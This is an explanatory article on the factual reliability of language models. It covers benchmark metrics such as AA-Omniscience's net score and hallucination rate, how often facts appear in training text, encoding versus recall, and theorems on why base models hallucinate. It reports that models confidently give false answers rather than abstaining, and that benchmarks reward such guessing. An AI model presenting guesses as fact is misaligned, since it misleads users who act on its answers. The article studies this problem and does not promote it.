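# Why AI answers are reliable on some questions and not on others, and how a system could tell

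## What makes an AI answer reliable, and how it is measured

Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer short factual questions, such as who wrote a novel, when a law came into force, or which two drugs a patient should not combine. They are almost always right on some kinds of question but often wrong on others, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. A system is reliable if a person can act on its answers without checking each one. This requires the system to give right answers and to decline when it doesn't have one. Researchers measure these two abilities separately because a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

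### Closed-book answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developers train on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. Further training on example conversations, with rewards for good replies, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The parameters then stay fixed. A fact from the training text remains in the finished model only through its effect on the parameters, and the model has no copy of the text to consult.

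Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many current models write out reasoning in the same way before they answer. A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from what it learned in training, without searching.

If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might put 98% of the probability on "Canberra" and 1% on "Sydney". If they ask what year a small-town bridge opened, it might put 9% on 1911, 8% on 1908 and the rest on dozens of other years. (These numbers are invented.) The model gives an answer either way, and its wording may not show that the year is a guess. Abstention, or declining to answer, is also a string of tokens, such as "I don't know". The model produces it only if training has made it more likely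 than a specific year.

The same question can also get different answers because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so one correct reply is weak evidence that the next will be correct too. Google DeepMind built a test, Humanity's First Exam, to measure how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

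### Knowledge cutoffs and retrieval

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Claude Opus 5, a model that the company Anthropic released in 2026, has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Without search, it can only abstain or guess when asked about the result of an election in October 2026. It can also fail on questions about events before the cutoff, since a model does not retain everything in its training text.

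Retrieval is the usual remedy. The model, or the software around it, decides that a question needs a search and writes a query. A search engine returns documents, usually web pages, and the software adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model then produces its answer token by token, as before. The documents can be newer than the training cutoff and can contain facts too obscure for the model to have learned in training. But each added step can fail. The system may not search when it should, the query may be poor, the page may be wrong or out of date, or the model may misread it.

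Stored knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model needs it to choose the right search terms. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark of factual knowledge, gives an example. A user asks about "MCP" in a context where it clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence", and its answer would then be wrong however good the search engine was.

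### Right, wrong and unanswered

A test of factual knowledge needs at least three outcomes for each question: the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly, or abstains. The table applies three measures based on these outcomes to two invented assistants given the same 100 questions. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Assistant B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

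| Measure | Definition | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 70% | 60% |
| Coverage | questions answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 65% |
| Selective risk | wrong answers ÷ questions answered | 30% | 8% |

A has higher accuracy, but a person who acts on every answer they get will act on a wrong one about four times as often with A as with B. A is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, but B is better for drug doses. Ranking by accuracy alone would put A first in both cases, which rewards guessing. Selective risk alone can mislead in the opposite direction, because a system can usually lower it by answering fewer questions, so it means little unless coverage is reported too.

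### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, counts abstentions separately from errors. An automated pipeline built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew its questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. They covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Each question had to have one short, exact answer that only an expert would know. The pipeline rewrote vague questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded others, such as one about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

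The models get no documents or search tool, so the benchmark measures only closed-book answers. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0 million" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without a reliable table, the reply counts as not attempted.

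In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of its benchmark, which has 3,000 questions instead of the original 6,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. The company notes in its methodology that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Because it removed easy questions, the results describe how models perform at the edge of what they know, not how often they err on everyday questions.

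Besides accuracy, the benchmark has two measures of its own:

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially right + unanswered)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the benchmark applies it to every incorrect answer. The hallucination rate excludes the questions that the model got right. It measures how often, on the remaining questions, the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

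The early November 2026 standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show that different measures can rank models differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its "Max" reasoning-effort setting, has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. One can estimate from these figures how many questions each model got right, got wrong and left unanswered, assuming no answer was partially right.

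If Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly, and the percentage right minus the percentage wrong is 46, then it answers 22% wrong and leaves the remaining 10% unanswered. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let *r* be the percentage right. The percentage wrong is 0.11 × (100 − *r*), and *r* minus that percentage is 54, so 1.11 × *r* = 65. About 59% are therefore right, 5% wrong and 37% unanswered (the three add up to 101 because of rounding). In the terms of the table above, Fable 5.1 has a coverage of about 90% and a selective risk of about 24%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a coverage of about 63% and a selective risk of about 7%.

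These splits are derived by assuming that no answers are partially right, but real models do give some. In an older result, from September 2026 on the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That works out at about 24% wrong, 7% unanswered and 2% partially right, so ignoring partial answers changes the figures by only a couple of points. Another Claude model also slightly affects the Fable 5.1 results, because Anthropic's servers pass it requests that trip a safety filter.

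Fable 5.1's hallucination rate on the current version is 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. The share of its answers that are false is much lower, about 24%, on questions chosen for their difficulty. The hallucination rate can also rise sharply when little else has changed. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it rose from 63.6% to 72.6% on the original questions. Wrong answers rose only from about 22 to about 24 per 100 questions, and right answers rose by nearly the same amount, from 65.4 to 67.2, so the net score stayed level.

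A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings of September 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. It was not in the top three for accuracy or for net score, and the third-highest net score was 43. With a 1% hallucination rate and a net score of at most 43, it can have answered at most about 44% of the questions correctly. The true figure is probably far lower for a model this small, since Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise with size. A model can get such a low rate by refusing nearly every question, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

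The net score is harder to game, but it can still be gamed. A program that always abstains would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models in the first round of tests, in November 2025. Only three models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. No real model came close to always abstaining, since every one attempted at least 42% of the questions. The leading models now score around 50, so a program that always abstains would no longer be competitive.

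A deeper problem with the net score is that one wrong answer always cancels one right answer. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of a milder penalty of half a point. Based on the splits derived above, that change would put Fable 5.1 at about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon at about 56, which is a tie given the rounding. With a full-point penalty, Gemini leads by eight, and with a two-point penalty it would lead by more than 25. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good of a right one, and that differs between a student's quiz and a pharmacist's question.

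### What an average hides

All these measures are averages over different kinds of questions, so they can hide a kind on which a system fails most of the time. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. Of these, 900 concern well-known, settled facts, and it gets 98% of them right. The other 100 concern things that changed in the past few months, and it gets 30% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 91.2%, but 70 of its 88 errors are on the questions about recent changes, and a user who asks mainly about such things will get a wrong answer about 70% of the time. A higher average would not necessarily help that user, because going from 98% to 99% on the settled facts raises overall accuracy as much as going from 30% to 39% on the recent changes.

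Results also vary by subject. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and science. But subject is only a rough guide to the risk of a wrong answer, because a subject like law includes both famous constitutional clauses and county-court rulings that only a handful of pages mention.

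Three properties of a question affect how reliable the answer is, whatever the subject. The first is how often the fact appears in the sources, because a model has far more chances to learn a fact repeated in thousands of documents than one mentioned in two. The second is how recently the fact changed, because training text from before the change supports an outdated answer. The third is whether the sources disagree, because a single confident answer then overstates what is known.

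AA-Omniscience mostly concerns the first of these properties. Most facts that only experts know probably appear in few documents. The benchmark largely excludes disagreement because its pipeline kept only questions with a single correct answer. Recent change also plays a small part, because questions specify the software version or year where it matters, and fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set concerned facts that first became public in 2025.

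## How often a fact appears in the training text

The more often a fact appears in the text a model trains on, the more likely the model is to answer a question about it correctly. Researchers test this using several measures of frequency. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the field and finds no agreed definition of "long-tail knowledge", the usual name for facts that appear rarely.

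Popularity is how much attention the subject of a question gets, measured for example by views of its Wikipedia page. The relevant document count is the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The number of exposures is how many times a statement of the fact itself appears during training. One document can contain several exposures or none, and training on the same document again repeats them.

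These measures can differ widely for an obscure fact about a famous person. For example, Charles Dickens sailed to America in 1842 on the Britannia, a Cunard steamer. Dickens is very popular, but far fewer documents mention both him and the ship. Some of those never say that he sailed on it, such as a history of Cunard that describes the ship in one chapter and quotes Dickens in another. The number of exposures is smaller still, and the model can learn the fact only from exposures.

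*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found this gap in questions about universities, museums, bridges and the like. Li measured a subject's prominence by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. For subjects with one to five editions, models got 30% of names and 26% of founding or opening years right. For subjects with 16 or more, they got 73% of names right but only 47% of years, though this group had just 39 questions. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge by name but few say when it opened. A system that judged its risk of error by a subject's fame would be too confident about dates like these.

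### Counting documents in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted relevant documents in the training text of several open models. They used an entity linker, a program that recognises which people, places and things a text mentions, even under different names. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then ran the linker on the questions and answers in two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

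BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

The number of documents that mention the subject predicted accuracy less well than the number that mention both the subject and the answer. Accuracy rose with the subject count across all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model trained on many documents about Dickens may therefore still answer a question about him incorrectly if few of them contain the answer.

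Questions about rare facts in Natural Questions were not harder to understand than the others. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by comparing each human annotator's answers with those of four others. The annotators, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models showed the same pattern when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise, for example because they involve unusual names, but the comparison doesn't test this because the annotators could read the text.

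A retraining experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. Question difficulty cannot explain the drop, because both models answered the same questions. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which accounts for some of the drop.

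The counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the "relevant" documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained related but insufficient information, and 40% were no use. At that rate, only about three of every ten documents counted for a question would contain enough to answer it. The counts can still show a trend, but not how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact.

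Kandpal and colleagues also found that, on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. By extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on these questions, several million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. In their introduction, they give a lower figure of 10<sup>15</sup> for "competitive" accuracy. They also expected little improvement from collecting more text, because facts that were rare in one of their five text collections were usually rare in the others.

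### How many exposures a fact needs

Nobody can count exactly how often a fact appears in trillions of words of web text, so experimenters invent facts and add them to the training text a known number of times. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with 2,048 facts, for example that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They generated 200 to 300 short texts for each fact, such as adverts and forum replies, and mixed them into the training text of a model with 360 million parameters. They then tested the model on four-option multiple-choice questions. With no exposures to a fact, it got 34% right in English, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 96% after around 1,000.

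Repetition matters because a model partly forgets a fact after each exposure. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that added new facts during the training of OLMo-7B, an open model. Each encounter with a fact immediately raised the probability that the model gave to the right answer, but the probability then fell until the next encounter. A fact that recurs often can gain more from each encounter than it loses in between. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through training, found that models forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

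The number of times a model sees each fact in training also affects how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and measured the stored information in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A birth date in their data had 67,200 possible values, so storing one took about 16 bits. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one birth date took the capacity of about eight parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per parameter.

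Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, storing 2 bits per parameter, could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Real models store less than this partly because most of their training text contains little worth storing. When the researchers made seven-eighths of the training text junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Junk text from the web therefore interferes with learning rare facts far more than common ones. Putting a marker at the start of every useful text, much as a website's name might appear above its articles, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

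Repeating a fact in one language does little to help a model answer questions about it in another. In the small model that Gaber and colleagues trained on English and Arabic, an appearance of a fact in the other language helped about 1% as much as an appearance in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it helped about 6% as much. So a fact that thousands of Arabic pages repeat can still be effectively rare when someone asks about it in English.

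These results don't show how many times a fact must appear in the training text for a current chatbot to learn it. The experimental models were small, and picking an answer from four options is easier than producing it. Larger models probably need fewer exposures, since the larger BLOOM models were more accurate at the same document count.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can fail on a question because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but cannot produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls storing a fact "encoding" and producing it "recall". The paper introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark that measures the two separately, and tests 13 models on its 2,150 facts.

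One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. One task was to continue the text, and the other was to answer a question about the missing name. The model attempted each task eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if the model passed either task without reasoning first.

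The recall test had four questions, given without the Wikipedia text. Two asked for the bassist, in different words, and two asked for the band. The model had to answer all four correctly to pass.

The strongest models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33%. Smaller models more often failed to encode facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

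The researchers also compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table gives their results for Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Facts both encoded and recalled | 60% | 84% |

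The model failed on about 40 of every 100 facts from little-read pages. It had encoded about 35 of these but could not recall them, and it had not encoded the other 5 or 6. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in the strongest models.

However, the scoring rules exaggerate the contrast. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of passing any encoding or recall task about a popular fact, and an 85% chance for a rare one. If the results were independent, it would encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, a gap of 2 percentage points, but recall 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. Real results are not independent, so the rules have a smaller effect than this, but they probably explain some of the difference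 between the two gaps.

Reasoning provides separate evidence that many of the facts are stored. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each question concerns a single fact, so there is little to work out. Reasoning seems to help by bringing up related details that lead to the answer, much as a person might remember a name by thinking about where they heard it. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to about 12.

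Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions they could not otherwise answer. But if a model makes up a detail while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not reason as well as they could about such questions by default, and that further training can teach them to reason better.

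Recall also depends on the direction of the question, an effect called the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" may be able to answer "What is A?" but not "What is B?" In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model could recognise answers that it failed to produce. Seeing a fact in training therefore seems to help most with questions that follow the order of the text.

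Small models may have almost nothing to recall about some rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy closely followed a subject's popularity on Wikipedia, and their question set, PopQA, has become a standard test of rare facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that small models had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence, and ranked every possible first token by the probability the model gave it. For Mistral-7B, the correct token had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA, which mostly covers common facts, but 42 on PopQA. On 35% of these PopQA errors, the correct token was not in the top 100.

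### Rare facts in current models

WikiProfile seems at first to refute the forecast that rare facts would need enormous models. Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly 95% of the facts from rarely read pages. Google and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, but Li estimates that GPT-5 has about as much factual knowledge as an open model with 2 trillion parameters. The lower of the two forecasts was 500 times that size.

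But the facts in WikiProfile are not very rare. They come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers chose facts that even small models were likely to have encoded. Even a page that few people read is part of Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. Much knowledge is not in Wikipedia. In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and Wikipedia did not cover 43% of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000.

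Li tested rarer facts by running 201 models on a benchmark of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest tier includes questions about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. The strongest models got only about 22–28% of that tier right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Reasoning helped most on the middle tiers and not at all on the hardest one. If reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has stored, this suggests that most of the rarest facts were never stored. However, the hardest tier is hard by design, because it consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong.

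Li's results also support the trend behind the old forecast. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Release date made no measurable difference among models of the same size. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but they are still less accurate than large ones on obscure facts.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern when they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. To estimate how well the training text covered a topic, they used the number of scholarly works about it. Across 16 open models, they fitted this curve:

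Quality = σ(α log<sub>10</sub> *P* + β log<sub>10</sub> *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve explains 60% of the variation in scores. The fitted values of α and β are 1.48 and 0.46, so making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

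When asked for ten references on a topic, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic, which is far below the forecasts from 2023 but about 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate may be too high, because ten references are almost a third of the 32 works on that topic, and a model would score badly even if it knew several of them well. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works.

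Models have even more trouble with rare facts about people who share a name with others. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognised 45% of researchers with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian names. Documents about a person may teach a model little about them if their name usually refers to someone else.

Models sometimes say less about rare subjects but remain almost as accurate. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts about the most popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular, but the share of its statements that were correct barely changed, at 79% and 76%. GPT-5 was less accurate on rare subjects in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which scored the accuracy of long answers. Its scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones.

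Error rates also depend on the kind of answer. In Li's tests, models got 37–47% of questions about founding years wrong, but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Capitals are better known, but years are also easier to make up, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible.

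## The argument that rare facts lead to wrong answers

A model that never learned when a bridge opened often gives a year instead of saying it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two causes. The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate text, and a good imitation includes specific claims about rare facts, whether or not the model has learned them. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

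The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The argument about the first stage extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The original theorem covers only text that a model generates without being asked a question, and the extension adds questions and the answer "I don't know".

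### Producing true statements and judging them

The theorem is about base models, the product of the first stage of training, before developers turn them into assistants. A base model is trained to give each piece of text about the same probability as the text has in the source of the training data. Such a model doesn't obviously have to make errors, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, nor does one that only repeats passages from an error-free training text. But both are bad imitations of the language as a whole.

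Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the same source as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can sort this pile. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods in all, the rule is to label a statement true when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and false otherwise. For any base model,

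Error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − δ

The error rate is the share of false statements in the model's output, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the pile that the model labels wrongly. *V* is the number of true statements, usually tiny compared with *E*. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of statements above the 1/*E* threshold in the model's output and the share in real text.

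The proof considers the two ways of mislabelling a statement. If the model labels a falsehood true, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes produce it. If it labels many true statements false, it gives low probabilities to statements that make up much of real text. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as real text contains them. True low-probability statements can make up at most *V*/*E* of its output, so nearly all the rest of its low-probability output must be false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half the pile.

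The result matters only where it is hard to judge whether an answer is correct. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never come across a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary and give the example of what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, they see no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger.

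Many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a model can guess the century in which a university was founded from its name and country alone. The 2023 theorem assumes that, given the training text, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but its guarantee weakens as the facts become more predictable. The argument is therefore strongest for birthdays and exact dates, and weaker for facts that a model can partly infer.

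### Facts that appear once

Turning this into a number requires knowing how many facts the training text left out. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this from the text itself. Suppose the text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and one is removed at random. That person's birthday is now missing from the text only if no other statement gave it. The share of statements that appear just once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern a birthday not yet in the text.

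Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, *s*. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. In their example, 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once. This would be the case if 200,000 little-known people had one statement each and 50,000 better-known people shared another 800,000, since 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 is 20%. The rate is 20% even though the little-known people make up 80% of everyone in the text, because it is a share of statements rather than of people.

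For arbitrary facts, whatever the model's design or size, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

Error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term allows for chance variation in which facts the training text includes. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can do almost as well as the bound permits. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

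| Birthday statements in the training text | Allowance for chance | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate that a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | no limit | 33% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The paper's informal summary is that base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. As the table shows, the proof guarantees nearly that error rate for a very large number of statements, much less for a million, and nothing below about 330,000. The 2023 theorem has a much smaller allowance, 0.7 points for a million documents, but it does not cover answers to questions.

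The 20% figure also applies only if people ask about each birthday as often as it comes up in the source of the training text. Einstein's birthday would then count far more than a little-known person's. Someone who asks mainly about little-known people would get wrong answers much more often.

The theorem guarantees errors about people whose birthdays the text never gave. The birthdays it gave exactly once only help estimate how many were left out. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once. They apply this to invented references, which have led to fines for lawyers who cited non-existent cases. Most publications appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so the theorem does not explain why models make up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the references.

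Real models make far more errors on rare facts than the minimum set by the theorem, because they often fail on facts that appeared several times in their training text, including some that they have stored but cannot recall. Facts missing from the training text therefore account for only some of the errors.

Kalai and colleagues' framework also allows for causes of wrong answers besides rare facts, including what they call poor models. The researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten attempts DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The question contained all the information needed, so the wrong answers didn't come from a missing fact.

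### Why the bound applies only to base models

In this theorem, calibration means that the model's probabilities for pieces of text match how often such text occurs. The term usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The first stage of training tends to make a model calibrated in the theorem's sense. Suppose a model produces above-threshold statements more often than they occur in real text. Scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so if the model is flexible enough, training would make that adjustment.

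This is a weak requirement. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability also has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the requirement becomes stricter as the statements are divided into finer groups before their frequencies are compared. The uniform model passes when all the statements are in one group, but as the groups get finer, eventually only a model that closely matches the true frequencies can pass.

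Later training can make a model less well calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated before it was trained with rewards and much less so afterwards. The charts measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is not the kind in the theorem, so they are only suggestive. But in the birthday example, a δ of 0.2 would cancel the bound. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

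Kalai and colleagues accept this. They describe a simple system that never errs because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, says that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining.

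*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that false answers are inevitable for every model a computer can run. Its main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model gets the second question wrong, and so on, which leaves every model with at least one wrong answer.

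But this "truth" is chosen only to make the models on the list wrong, so the proof doesn't show how often a model will get birthdays wrong. It also counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the correct answer. It therefore establishes that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model can fall short by sometimes abstaining, without ever giving a false answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) discusses a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues that explicitly allows for abstention. Under the theorem's definition of consistent reasoning, a system that reasons consistently and always answers must give infinitely many false answers on some classes of problem, and avoiding them requires the ability to give up.

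Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a model cannot avoid errors just by being badly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. In the setting of the 2023 theorem, a calibrated model that has missed many facts must innovate, and any model that innovates, calibrated or not, will almost certainly produce falsehoods. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. The proof again assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not cover a model that correctly infers a new fact from a pattern.

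*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in models simple enough to control. Each model chose the next item in a record based only on the one before it. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows an error rate below the singleton rate here because calibration also got worse.

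Miao and Kearns then tried deliberately making calibration worse. In some experiments, they further trained language models on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, although the reduction was statistically significant in only six of the eight set-ups. Repetition makes a model overconfident in statements it has seen, which leaves less probability for new ones. The finding fits Das and Srivastava's result, but it doesn't show that repetition would work in the full-scale training of a chatbot.

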